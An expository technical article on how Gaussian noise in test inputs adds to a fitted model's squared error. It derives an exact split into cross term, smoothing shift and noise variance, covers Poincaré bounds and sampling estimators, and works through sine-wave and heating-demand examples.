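# How Gaussian input noise adds to a model's test error, and the trade-off between clean and noisy accuracy

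## Clean error, perturbed error and the two kinds of variance

A machine-learning model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to example data, and its test error is its average error on further examples from the same source. These examples are usually as clean as the training data, but inputs in everyday use are often noisier, because a thermometer's readings fluctuate or a camera adds grain in poor light. A common way to study the effect is to add random Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to a finished model's test inputs and measure the error again. The error usually rises, by an amount that depends on the strength of the noise and on how steeply the model's output changes with its input. A model with a flatter response therefore tends to lose less accuracy. Flattening the response can reduce accuracy on clean inputs, though it does not always do so.

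### One model, two errors

Let $f$ be the trained model, $x$ an input with $d$ coordinates, and $y$ the target, the value the model should output. A single thermometer reading has $d = 1$. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d = 3{,}072$. The noise $\delta$ is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. This is written $\delta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

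With $E$ for an average, the clean error and the perturbed error are

$$R_0 = E\,(y - f(x))^2, \qquad R_\sigma = E\,(y - f(x+\delta))^2 .$$

$R_0$ averages the error over test examples, and $R_\sigma$ averages it over test examples and noise. Both use the same model and the same target. Keeping the same target means assuming that noise doesn't change the correct answer, so a grainy photograph of a frog should still be classified as a frog. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes this assumption explicitly for images. The assumption is safe for mild noise but becomes harder to justify once the noise hides the subject.

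Suppose a model predicts a building's heating demand in kilowatts from the outdoor temperature as $f(x) = 30 - 2x$. At 5 degrees it predicts 20, and the true demand is 21, so the clean squared error is 1. If the thermometer reading has added Gaussian noise $\delta$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, the prediction becomes $20 - 2\delta$ and the error becomes $1 + 2\delta$. A draw of $\delta = -0.5$ makes the prediction exactly right, but the average squared error is $1 + 4 \times 0.25 = 2$, twice the clean value. Because this model is a straight line, noise leaves its average prediction at 20 and only spreads the predictions out. With a curved model, noise also shifts the average prediction, which can raise or lower the error.

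Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measured the perturbed error of fixed networks on five data sets. They set the noise's standard deviation to $\sigma$ times that of each feature, and reported a level that the perturbed error stays below with 95 per cent probability. For classification, they measured error as the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. With noise on every numeric feature, a curve fitted to their results reached twice the clean error at $\sigma \approx 0.15$ for handwritten digits and at 0.30 for breast-cancer diagnosis. For heart disease, it was 1.94 times the clean error at $\sigma = 1$.

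The ratio $R_\sigma / R_0$ overstates the robustness of the heart-disease network, which has the lowest ratio of the three. Its clean error was 0.106, against 0.014 for the digits, so its error could rise much more before doubling. Levene and Harris also added no noise to categorical features, which made up 19 of its 28 inputs. The difference $R_\sigma - R_0$ is often more informative than the ratio.

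### Variance over training sets

Statisticians already use the word "variance" for one part of test error, and the part they mean has nothing to do with noisy test inputs. Suppose that targets follow $y = f_\star(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f_\star(x)$ is the average target at $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is label noise with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. Draw a training set $D$ at random, fit a model $f_D$ to it, and imagine repeating this many times. Write $\bar f(x)$ for the average of $f_D(x)$ over all those training sets. At a fixed clean input,

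$$E\,(y - f_D)^2 = E\,\big[\varepsilon + (f_\star - \bar f) + (\bar f - f_D)\big]^2 = \tau^2 + (f_\star - \bar f)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_D(f_D).$$

The cross terms vanish because $\varepsilon$ averages to zero independently of the training set and $f_D$ averages to $\bar f$. This is the classical bias-variance decomposition, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) prove in full in *Mathematics of Data Science*. The middle term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over every possible training set.

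As a numerical check, suppose the true value is 10, there is no label noise, and three equally likely training sets produce the predictions 9, 11 and 13. The average squared error is $(1 + 1 + 9)/3 = 11/3$. The average prediction is 11, so the squared bias is 1. The variance is $(4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 8/3$, and the squared bias and variance add up to 11/3.

The variance term grows when the training set is small relative to the number of parameters, or when the input lies far from the training data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, caution that this additive form is specific to squared loss. Classification has analogous ideas but no single three-term identity.

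### Variance from noise in the test input

Adding noise to test inputs changes what is random. There is now one training set and one fitted model, and neither varies. The input varies instead, and the output varies with it. The noise variance of the output at $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}_\delta\, f(x + \delta),$$

with the model and the clean input held fixed. In the heating example it equals $2^2 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, which is precisely the rise in the error.

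The variance over training sets and the variance from input noise are different, and either can be zero while the other is large. A procedure that returns $f(x) = 100x$ whatever the training data has zero variance over training sets, but its noise variance is $10{,}000\,\sigma^2$. If a procedure instead predicts the average training target for every input, input noise cannot affect its output, but the prediction changes with the training set. When the training set and the test noise are both random, both variances contribute to the expected error.

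In practice the two can still be correlated. In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) added Gaussian noise to the inputs of image classifiers and computed the variance of the resulting change in the output, averaged over the output units. They derived an approximate formula in which this quantity is proportional to the variance across models trained on the same data with different random initialisations and optimiser randomness. Across popular convolutional networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, the logarithms of the clean test loss and this noise measure had a correlation of 0.97. For a narrower group of four architectures, the correlation between the two quantities was 0.65.

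That is good evidence that, among networks of this sort, those whose outputs are more sensitive to input noise also tend to generalise worse, but the two quantities are not interchangeable. The derivation needs strong assumptions about the distributions of weights and inputs, and it neglects bias because training loss is near zero. Forouzesh and colleagues themselves call it "rather crude". In the two toy procedures above, the link is completely absent.

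*TPV* (2025) makes a similar distinction for noise in a network's weights, between the variance from retraining the network and the variance from small weight changes around one fixed solution.

### Slopes and curvature

How much an output varies under noise depends on the shape of $f$ near the input. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ collects the slopes of the output along each coordinate:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

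The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length is the slope in that direction. The model's sensitivity is the squared length $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ averaged over the data. (Forouzesh and colleagues use "sensitivity" for their output variance, which also depends on the noise level.) A model with several outputs, such as one score per class, has a gradient for each output. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian matrix, and the sum of its squared entries, called the squared Frobenius norm, replaces the squared gradient length.

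Slopes alone do not describe how a function bends. For that one adds up the second derivatives along the coordinates:

$$\Delta f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The sum of second derivatives is positive where the function curves upward on balance, like a bowl, so the average output at points near $x$ is higher than the output at $x$. It is negative at the top of a dome and zero for any linear model. For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ has gradient $(2x_1, 3)$. At $(1, 2)$ the gradient is $(2, 3)$, with squared length 13, while the sum of second derivatives is 2 everywhere.

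### The length of a noise vector

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ is small in each pixel but adds up to a large vector across the whole image. The vector's squared length is $\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2$. Each term averages $\sigma^2$, so the total averages $\sigma^2 d$. In high dimensions, the fluctuations of the individual terms largely cancel, so the length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ on almost every draw. Ford and colleagues calculate a typical length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 5.54$ for CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.1$.

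A tail bound in the textbook by Bandeira and colleagues limits the probability that the noise vector's squared length differs from $\sigma^2 d$ by a fraction $t$ or more to at most $2e^{-dt^2/8}$, for $t$ below 1. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $t = 0.1$, the bound is about 4 per cent, so at least about 96 per cent of draws have a length within roughly 5 per cent of 5.54. The true spread is narrower, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Gaussian noise in many dimensions therefore behaves much like a step of fixed length in a random direction.

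### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its length. A linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ has gradient $w$ everywhere. Random noise changes its output by $w \cdot \delta$, which is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$. An adversary who can choose any perturbation of the same length, $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, will point it along $w$ and change the output by $\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\|w\|$. This is $\sqrt{d}$ times as much, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, because nearly all of a random perturbation lies in directions that do not affect the output. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same $\sqrt{d}$ factor for the size of perturbation that a linear classifier withstands.

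Robustness to random noise differs from adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues define both through the error set, the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Robustness to random corruption is the probability that a corrupted input falls outside that set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean input lies more than some chosen distance from the nearest point in that set. A classifier can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. In their example, a linear classifier that errs on only 1 per cent of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.1$ has an error 0.23 away from the clean image, while the noisy copies lie 5.54 away.

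Perturbed error, as defined here, is an average, so a low value does not guarantee robustness to an adversary. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) develops one intermediate notion, "probabilistic robustness", which requires a model to withstand most perturbations of an input but not necessarily all, because training against the worst case tends to be overly conservative.

### Why Gaussian noise, and what clipping does to it

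Gaussian noise is worth studying partly because it roughly resembles the noise of real instruments. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) uses it to represent sensor noise and environmental variation, at levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. However, *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) models camera noise with a variance that depends on the signal's brightness, whereas $N(0, \sigma^2 I)$ gives every pixel the same variance.

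Mathematical convenience probably matters more. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, its projection onto any line is also Gaussian, and averages over it often have closed forms, as in the heating example.

Some defences against adversarial perturbations also use Gaussian noise, either by training on noisy inputs or by averaging predictions over noisy copies. Ford and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise improved adversarial robustness, though less than training on adversarial perturbations directly. They also tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had already defeated, and none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Testing these defences on noisy inputs would have revealed their failures early, with much less computation than searching for the worst perturbation.

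Image pixel values are bounded because light cannot be negative, sensors saturate, and common file formats store values in a fixed range (*Noisier2Noise*, 2019). The usual method, which *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) takes from the ImageNet-C benchmark of corrupted photographs, adds Gaussian noise to pixels scaled between 0 and 1 and then clips values outside that range to the nearest limit, so the noise is no longer exactly Gaussian.

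The effect is clearest for a black pixel. Half the draws would make it darker than black, and clipping returns those to 0, so only the brightening draws change it. At $\sigma = 0.2$ its average value rises from 0 to about 0.08, according to a formula in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025). Clipping also removes half of the average squared noise, which makes the typical change smaller. *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026) puts the root-mean-square change at the boundary 29 per cent below $\sigma$. For an entirely black CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.1$, clipping reduces the typical length of the perturbation from 5.5 to 3.9.

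For a mid-grey pixel at $\sigma = 0.1$, the limits lie five standard deviations away and clipping almost never happens. At $\sigma = 0.5$ they lie one standard deviation away, and about 32 per cent of draws fall outside them. Formulas for unclipped noise should therefore be accurate for mild noise on photographs with few very dark or very bright areas. They are less reliable for strong noise or for images with large black backgrounds, where systematic brightening of the image, rather than random variation, may cause part of any measured rise in error.

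## The exact split of the error on noisy inputs

Noise in a test input shifts a model's average output and scatters individual outputs around that average. The contributions of these two effects to the average squared error add exactly, at every noise level and for any model whose noisy outputs have finite variance.

### The split at one input

Fix the model $f$, a test input $x$ and its target $y$, so that only the noise $\delta$ is random. The smoothed model is the output averaged over the noise, $f_\sigma(x) = E_\delta f(x+\delta)$. Adding and subtracting it splits the error of one noisy prediction into two parts:

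$$f(x+\delta) - y = \big[f_\sigma(x) - y\big] + \big[f(x+\delta) - f_\sigma(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is a constant. The second averages to zero, by the definition of $f_\sigma$. Squaring the sum gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product, and the product averages to zero as well. What remains is

$$E_\delta\,(f(x+\delta) - y)^2 = (f_\sigma(x) - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\delta f(x+\delta),$$

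and averaging over the test examples gives

$$R_\sigma = E\,(f_\sigma(x) - y)^2 + E\,\mathrm{Var}_\delta f(x+\delta).$$

In the heating example, each of these two terms equals 1.

The split uses the same algebra as the bias-variance decomposition, with draws of noise in place of draws of the training set. The noise must be independent of the target, but it need not be Gaussian, and $f$ need not be smooth. The split therefore also holds when the noisy inputs are clipped, provided that $f_\sigma$ averages over the clipped inputs. For a model with several outputs, the split applies to each output separately, and the resulting terms are summed.

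The term $E(f_\sigma(x) - y)^2$ is the clean error of the smoothed model, and it would be the only error of a predictor that returned $f_\sigma(x)$ itself. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) finds the same split when a model that is linear in its features is trained on randomly altered inputs. It expands the average training loss into the loss at the average output plus the output variance weighted by the loss function's second derivative. The expansion is exact for squared loss, whose second derivative is constant, and approximate for other smooth convex losses, such as the logistic loss used in classification. Even when the expansion is approximate, the average loss is at least the loss at the average output.

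### From two terms to four

The two-term split does not contain the clean error $R_0$. To bring it in, write the smoothed model's error as the clean residual plus the smoothing shift, $f_\sigma - y = (f - y) + (f_\sigma - f)$, and square again:

$$R_\sigma = R_0 + 2E\big[(f-y)(f_\sigma - f)\big] + E\,(f_\sigma - f)^2 + E\,\mathrm{Var}_\delta f(x+\delta).$$

The cross term follows the clean error and multiplies the residual by the smoothing shift. It is positive if noise tends to push the average output away from the target and negative if noise tends to push it closer. The squared shift measures how far the average output moves, regardless of direction, and the noise variance measures the scatter around the new average. Neither can be negative, so noise can lower the error only through the cross term.

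By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the cross term is at most $2\sqrt{R_0\,E(f_\sigma - f)^2}$, so noise cannot lower the error of a model with no clean error. Since $R_\sigma$ is never smaller than the noise variance, noise can lower the error only if the noise variance is below $R_0$.

Label noise affects only the clean error term. Its mean is zero at every input, so it averages out of the cross term, and the other two terms do not involve $y$. This is another reason to prefer the difference $R_\sigma - R_0$ to the ratio. Adding label noise with variance 1 to the heating example would raise the clean error from 1 to 2 and the perturbed error from 2 to 3. The ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5 with no change in the model, while the difference would stay at 1.

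The squared shift and the noise variance can be computed without labels. Their sum is the average squared change in the output, $E(f(x+\delta) - f(x))^2$, which Levene and Harris define alongside the perturbed error. This sum differs from $R_\sigma - R_0$ by exactly the cross term, which accounts for whether the predictions move toward or away from the labels. The sum measures only how much they move.

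### Models with no smoothing shift

A linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ has no smoothing shift under zero-mean noise, because the average of its outputs is its output at the average input. The cross term and the squared shift vanish, leaving

$$R_\sigma = R_0 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2.$$

Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia (2023), in *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift*, start from this identity for linear models with several outputs. They give each noise coordinate the variance $\eta^2/d$, so their second term is $\eta^2\|W\|_F^2/d$, where $W$ is the model's weight matrix. They call the two terms "bias" and "variance", but their bias is the clean error of one fitted model, with no averaging over training sets. They only require the coordinates of the test noise to be uncorrelated with mean zero and equal variance, so the noise need not be Gaussian. *Not all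 solutions are created equal* (2026) expands the squared error in the same way for a linear network with two layers of weights and noise in both the inputs and the weights, and the product of residual and noise again averages to zero.

Clipping changes this, even for a linear model. Clipped noise brightens dark pixels on average, which shifts the mean input and usually the average output too. *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (2022) derives the exact expected squared loss of a linear model under random input changes. This loss depends only on the mean and covariance of the changed input.

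For nonlinear models, leaving out the shift is a common approximation. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) assume that the effect of Gaussian noise on a network's class scores has mean zero, reasoning that the network is nearly linear close to the input. They report that a Gaussian distribution fits the scores of noise-trained networks well at $\sigma = 0.25$, which is stronger evidence for the assumed shape of the distribution than for its mean. *TPV* similarly linearises a network in its weights, which removes any shift caused by weight noise.

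*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* gives some idea of how much the omission matters, though its experiments used rotations, crops and blurs of images instead of Gaussian noise. It trained models on approximations to the augmented loss and compared their test predictions with those from training with the actual augmentation. On handwritten digits, keeping only the variance produced 6 to 9 times as much disagreement as keeping both the variance and the shift in the average features. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the shift seemed to matter much less. Its importance evidently depends on the model, which is a reason to measure it.

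### A perfect model of a sine wave

If a model is exactly right on clean inputs, with $f(x) = y = \sin(kx)$ and $x$ uniform over one period, the clean error and the cross term are both zero. All of its error under noise then comes from the squared shift and the noise variance.

The smoothed model follows from the addition formula,

$$\sin(kx + k\delta) = \sin(kx)\cos(k\delta) + \cos(kx)\sin(k\delta).$$

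The average of $\sin(k\delta)$ is zero by symmetry, and the average of $\cos(k\delta)$ is $u = \exp(-k^2\sigma^2/2)$, so $f_\sigma(x) = u\sin(kx)$. Smoothing reduces the wave's amplitude to $u$ times its original value without shifting the wave, because averaging mixes peaks with troughs.

The smoothing shift is $-(1-u)\sin(kx)$. The average of $\sin^2(kx)$ over a period is ½, so the squared shift is $\tfrac12(1-u)^2$. For the variance, note that $x + \delta$ is also uniform over the period once whole periods are removed. The average squared output is therefore still ½, and subtracting the average of $f_\sigma^2$ leaves $\tfrac12(1-u^2)$. Altogether,

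$$R_\sigma = \tfrac12(1-u)^2 + \tfrac12(1-u^2) = 1 - u.$$

At $k\sigma = 0.5$, where the noise has a standard deviation of about 8 per cent of a period, the squared shift is 0.007 and the variance is 0.111, so variance makes up nearly all of the total error of 0.118. At $k\sigma = 2$, or about 32 per cent of a period, the squared shift is 0.374 and the variance is 0.491, for a total of 0.865. Leaving out the shift here would miss more than two fifths of the error.

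As the noise grows, $u$ approaches 0 and the perfect model's error, $1 - u$, approaches 1. A model that always predicts 0 has an error of ½ at every noise level, so it has a lower error than the perfect model when $k\sigma$ exceeds about 1.18.

### When noise lowers the error

A model that is wrong in the right place can benefit from noise. Let $f(x) = \cos x$ and consider the single input $x = 0$ with the target $y = 0$. The clean prediction is 1, so the clean error is 1. That prediction sits at the top of the wave, where a step in either direction brings the output down towards the target. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the smoothed prediction is $\exp(-0.125) = 0.882$, and the perturbed error is

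$$E\cos^2\delta = \tfrac12\big(1 + e^{-2\sigma^2}\big) = 0.80.$$

The cross term contributes −0.235, which outweighs the squared shift of 0.014 and the variance of 0.024 combined. If the target were 2 instead, the same downward shift would be away from it, so the cross term would be +0.235 and the error would rise from 1 to 1.27.

Noise can still raise the error when the cross term is negative. In the sine wave example, the model might overshoot by a factor of two, with $f(x) = 2\sin(kx)$ and the target still $\sin(kx)$. Smoothing shrinks the overshoot, so the cross term is again negative, but doubling the output quadruples the noise variance. At $k\sigma = 0.5$ the error rises from 0.50 to 0.735.

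| Model and target | Noise | Clean error | Cross term | Squared shift | Noise variance | Perturbed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin(kx)$, target $\sin(kx)$ | $k\sigma = 0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| $\sin(kx)$, target $\sin(kx)$ | $k\sigma = 2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.374 | 0.491 | 0.865 |
| $2\sin(kx)$, target $\sin(kx)$ | $k\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.500 | −0.235 | 0.028 | 0.442 | 0.735 |
| $\cos x$ at $x = 0$, target 0 | $\sigma = 0.5$ | 1 | −0.235 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.803 |
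| $\cos x$ at $x = 0$, target 2 | $\sigma = 0.5$ | 1 | +0.235 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 1.273 |

More generally, the perturbed error of the model $c\sin(kx)$ exceeds its clean error by $c(1-u)$. On this data, noise therefore lowers the error only if $c$ is negative, which means the model's wave is upside down. Noise can easily lower the error at one input, but it lowers the average over a whole data set only if the residuals and shifts systematically oppose each other.

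Measurements that appear to show noise reducing the error therefore need careful interpretation. Levene and Harris expect the perturbed error to fluctuate around the clean error at small $\sigma$, because each measurement uses a finite number of noise draws. Their curve fitting can also make noise appear to help. For breast-cancer diagnosis with noise on every feature, their fitted value at $\sigma = 0$ is 0.88 times the clean error, although the ratio there must be exactly 1.

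### Bounds on the noise variance

The noise variance depends on how steep the model is near the input. For Gaussian noise, two averages of the slope bracket it:

$$\sigma^2\|\nabla f_\sigma(x)\|^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}_\delta f(x+\delta) \;\le\; \sigma^2 E_\delta\|\nabla f(x+\delta)\|^2.$$

The upper bound is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which averages the squared gradient norm over the noisy inputs. The lower bound averages the gradient before squaring its norm, so gradients in opposite directions cancel. For a smooth model, both gradient terms approach $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ as $\sigma$ shrinks, and the variance approaches $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$.

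Both bounds follow from an exact series, which is easiest to derive with one input coordinate. Write $\delta = \sigma z$, with $z$ a standard Gaussian variable. Moving the centre of the noise from $x$ to $x + h$ multiplies the Gaussian density by $e^{tz - t^2/2}$, where $t = h/\sigma$, so

$$f_\sigma(x+h) = E\big[f(x+\sigma z)\,e^{tz - t^2/2}\big].$$

The exponential expands in powers of $t$ as $\sum_j \mathrm{He}_j(z)\,t^j/j!$. The coefficients $\mathrm{He}_j$ are the Hermite polynomials, beginning $1$, $z$ and $z^2 - 1$. Matching this expansion with the Taylor series of $f_\sigma$ around $x$ gives

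$$E\big[f(x+\sigma z)\,\mathrm{He}_j(z)\big] = \sigma^j f_\sigma^{(j)}(x).$$

The Hermite polynomials are orthogonal under a Gaussian average, and the average of $\mathrm{He}_j^2$ is $j!$. They work like perpendicular axes, so the average squared output is the sum of its squared components, as in Pythagoras' theorem. The component with $j = 0$ is $f_\sigma(x)^2$, and removing it leaves the variance. With any number of input coordinates the result is

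$$\mathrm{Var}_\delta f(x+\delta) = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{\sigma^{2j}}{j!}\,\big\|\nabla^j f_\sigma(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $\|\nabla^j f_\sigma\|^2$ adds up the squares of all the $j$-th partial derivatives.

Deslandes and Houdré (2024), in *Variance Bounds*, state the Poincaré inequality and this series for one standard Gaussian variable, and bound the partial sums for several variables. Kabluchko (2026), in *Central limit theorems for conic intrinsic volumes and Wiener chaos analysis*, gives the split into Hermite components in any dimension and identifies the linear component with the average gradient. Replacing $f(x)$ by $f(x + \sigma z)$ in their formulas gives the powers of $\sigma$.

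The lower bound keeps only the $j = 1$ term of the series. For the upper bound, Kabluchko shows that the average squared gradient contains the same components, each multiplied by its order $j$. Every order is at least 1, so the average squared gradient cannot be smaller than the variance. The two are equal only if there are no components beyond the constant and linear ones, as *Normal Convergence Using Malliavin Calculus With Applications and Examples* (2017) also states. Both bounds are therefore exact for a linear model. The inequality does not weaken as inputs are added, because its constant is 1 in any dimension, as *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) points out. It applies to an image with 3,072 coordinates as well as to one thermometer reading.

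The sine wave shows how tight the bounds are. Averaged over the period, they are $\tfrac12 k^2\sigma^2u^2$ and $\tfrac12 k^2\sigma^2$. At $k\sigma = 0.5$ that is 0.097 and 0.125, on either side of the true 0.111. At $k\sigma = 2$ it is 0.037 and 2, which says little about a variance of 0.491. The series stays exact in both cases, since

$$\tfrac12u^2\sum_{j\ge1}\frac{(k\sigma)^{2j}}{j!} = \tfrac12u^2\big(e^{k^2\sigma^2}-1\big) = \tfrac12(1-u^2).$$

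At the lower noise level, the slope of the smoothed model accounts for 88 per cent of the sum. At the higher level, the third and fourth derivatives make the largest contributions.

Adding a second-derivative term narrows the range considerably if the noise is mild and the model is smooth. In the multivariate bounds of Deslandes and Houdré, the variance exceeds $\sigma^2\|\nabla f_\sigma(x)\|^2$ by at least $\tfrac12\sigma^4\|\nabla^2 f_\sigma(x)\|^2$ and at most $\tfrac12\sigma^4E\|\nabla^2 f(x+\delta)\|^2$. For the sine wave at $k\sigma = 0.5$, the variance is therefore between 0.110 and 0.113.

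The upper bound can be far too large for a function with small, rapid ripples. The ripple $0.01\sin(1000x)$ has steep slopes, so at $\sigma = 0.1$ the bound, averaged over a period, is 0.5. But the ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, and its true noise variance is 0.00005, ten thousand times smaller than the bound. A large average squared gradient therefore means that noise might scatter the output, but the size of the scatter also depends on how far the input can move before the slope changes.

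The upper bound, which comes from the Poincaré inequality, still holds for functions with kinks, because the inequality requires only first derivatives that exist almost everywhere and behave well under integration. It therefore covers ReLU networks, whose outputs consist of flat or sloping pieces joined at corners. It does not cover functions with jumps. For example, a function that outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it has zero slope everywhere except at the threshold, yet its noise variance for an input exactly at the threshold is ¼. The lower bound and the series still apply to this function, because Gaussian smoothing turns the jump into a smooth ramp. For an input at the threshold, the lower bound is $1/(2\pi) \approx 0.16$.

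### Estimating the terms from noisy copies

Few trained networks have a formula for $f_\sigma$, so the terms have to come from sampling. For each of $n$ test inputs $x_i$, compute the clean output $f(x_i)$, then draw $K$ independent noise vectors and run the model on each noisy copy. Let $m_i$ be the mean of the $K$ noisy outputs and $s_i^2$ their sample variance, with divisor $K-1$. Averaging the following over the test inputs estimates the four terms without bias:

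- clean error: $(f(x_i) - y_i)^2$
- cross term: $2\,(f(x_i) - y_i)(m_i - f(x_i))$
- squared shift: $(m_i - f(x_i))^2 - s_i^2/K$
- noise variance: $s_i^2$

Only the squared shift needs a correction. The mean $m_i$ of a finite sample differs from $f_\sigma(x_i)$ by a random amount whose variance is the noise variance divided by $K$. Squaring this difference adds a positive bias, so even a linear model would appear to have a shift. Subtracting $s_i^2/K$ removes the bias on average. The cross term is linear in $m_i$, so its random differences average to zero.

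For the sine wave at $k\sigma = 0.5$, the true squared shift is 0.0069. With ten noisy copies per input, the uncorrected estimate averages 0.0180, about 2.6 times the true value. The corrected estimate is right on average, with a standard error of about 0.0002 for a test set of 10,000 inputs. The same subtraction applies to $(m_i - y_i)^2$ when estimating the smoothed model's error in the two-term split.

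With $K = 2$, the corrected squared shift is the product of the two output changes, $(f(x_i + \delta_1) - f(x_i))(f(x_i + \delta_2) - f(x_i))$. At any $K$, the corrected squared shift can be negative for an individual input. Replacing negative values with zero before averaging would bring the bias back.

The four estimates add up exactly to the direct estimate of the perturbed error, the mean of $(y_i - f(x_i + \delta))^2$ over all the noisy copies, which provides a convenient check on the code. The test for whether noise has raised or lowered the error should use the spread of the per-input differences between noisy and clean error, because the two errors at one input usually rise and fall together. Adding noisy copies reduces the uncertainty due to the noise draws but not the uncertainty due to a small test set. A linear model also has an exact answer to compare with, and *A Data-Augmentation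 Is Worth A Thousand Samples* uses its exact loss to check the accuracy of sampled estimates in training.

Sampling outputs is much faster than computing gradients. Forouzesh and colleagues needed about 0.09 seconds per network for their output-variance measure and 1.17 seconds for the norm of the Jacobian, which requires a backward pass through the network. Their measure differs slightly from the noise variance defined here. They take the variance over inputs and noise together, so it also includes differences in the smoothing shift between inputs. They also average the changes across the class outputs before taking the variance, so a rise in one score can cancel a fall in another. Computing $s_i^2$ separately for each input and output, then adding over the outputs, avoids both effects with the same amount of computation.

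The Poincaré bounds do need gradients. The upper bound is the average squared gradient length at the noisy copies. The lower bound requires averaging the gradient vectors over the copies of each input before squaring, then applying the same kind of correction to each coordinate. When only a model's outputs are available, the average gradient can be estimated from the relation $\nabla f_\sigma(x) = E[\delta f(x+\delta)]/\sigma^2$, but this estimate is very noisy in high dimensions. For a linear model on CIFAR-10 images, even after subtracting $f(x)$ from each output, 100 noisy copies per image give an average vector whose uncorrected squared length is about 32 times too large.

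## Small noise: the slope term and the curvature term

For small noise, the exact split simplifies to a formula that uses only the model's first and second derivatives at the clean inputs. The formula shows how quickly the error starts to rise and why a flatter response usually slows the rise.

### The second-order expansion

Write $H$ for the Hessian of $f$ at $x$, the $d \times d$ matrix of its second partial derivatives. Taylor's theorem gives

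$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \nabla f \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

Subtracting $y$, squaring, and keeping everything up to second order in $\delta$ gives

$$(f(x+\delta)-y)^2 = (f-y)^2 + 2(f-y)\,\nabla f\cdot\delta + (\nabla f\cdot\delta)^2 + (f-y)\,\delta^\top H\delta + \dots$$

The noise has mean zero, so the term linear in $\delta$ averages to zero. The noise coordinates are uncorrelated with variance $\sigma^2$, so $(\nabla f\cdot\delta)^2$ averages to $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, and $\delta^\top H\delta$ averages to $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$, which is $\Delta f$. Averaging over the test examples then gives

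$$R_\sigma \approx R_0 + \sigma^2 E\|\nabla f\|^2 + \sigma^2 E\big[(f-y)\,\Delta f\big].$$

The slope term is $\sigma^2$ times the sensitivity and is never negative, but the curvature term can have either sign. Third-order terms average to zero because the noise is symmetric, so for a smooth model the first neglected terms are proportional to $\sigma^4$.

The slope and curvature terms approximate two terms of the exact split. The slope term is the leading part of the noise variance, and the curvature term is the cross term with the smoothing shift approximated by $\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta f$. The squared shift is approximately $\tfrac14\sigma^4(\Delta f)^2$, which is negligible at order $\sigma^2$.

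The model $\cos x$ at $x = 0$ with target 0 has only a curvature term, because its slope there is zero. The residual is 1 and the second derivative is −1, so the predicted error is $1 - \sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 0.5$ this is 0.75, while the true error is 0.80. For the overshooting model $2\sin(kx)$ at $k\sigma = 0.5$, the clean error is 0.50. The slope term adds 0.50 and the curvature term subtracts 0.25, so the predicted error is 0.75, while the true error is 0.735.

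### Webb, Matsuoka and Bishop

Webb (1994), in *Functional approximation by feed-forward networks*, studied this problem, in which a model is trained on clean data and then used on noisy inputs. For noise that is large compared with the spacing of the training examples, his least-squares solution is a radial basis function network, a sum of bumps centred on the training inputs. For small noise, he showed that adding a specific penalty to the training error improves generalisation to noisy inputs.

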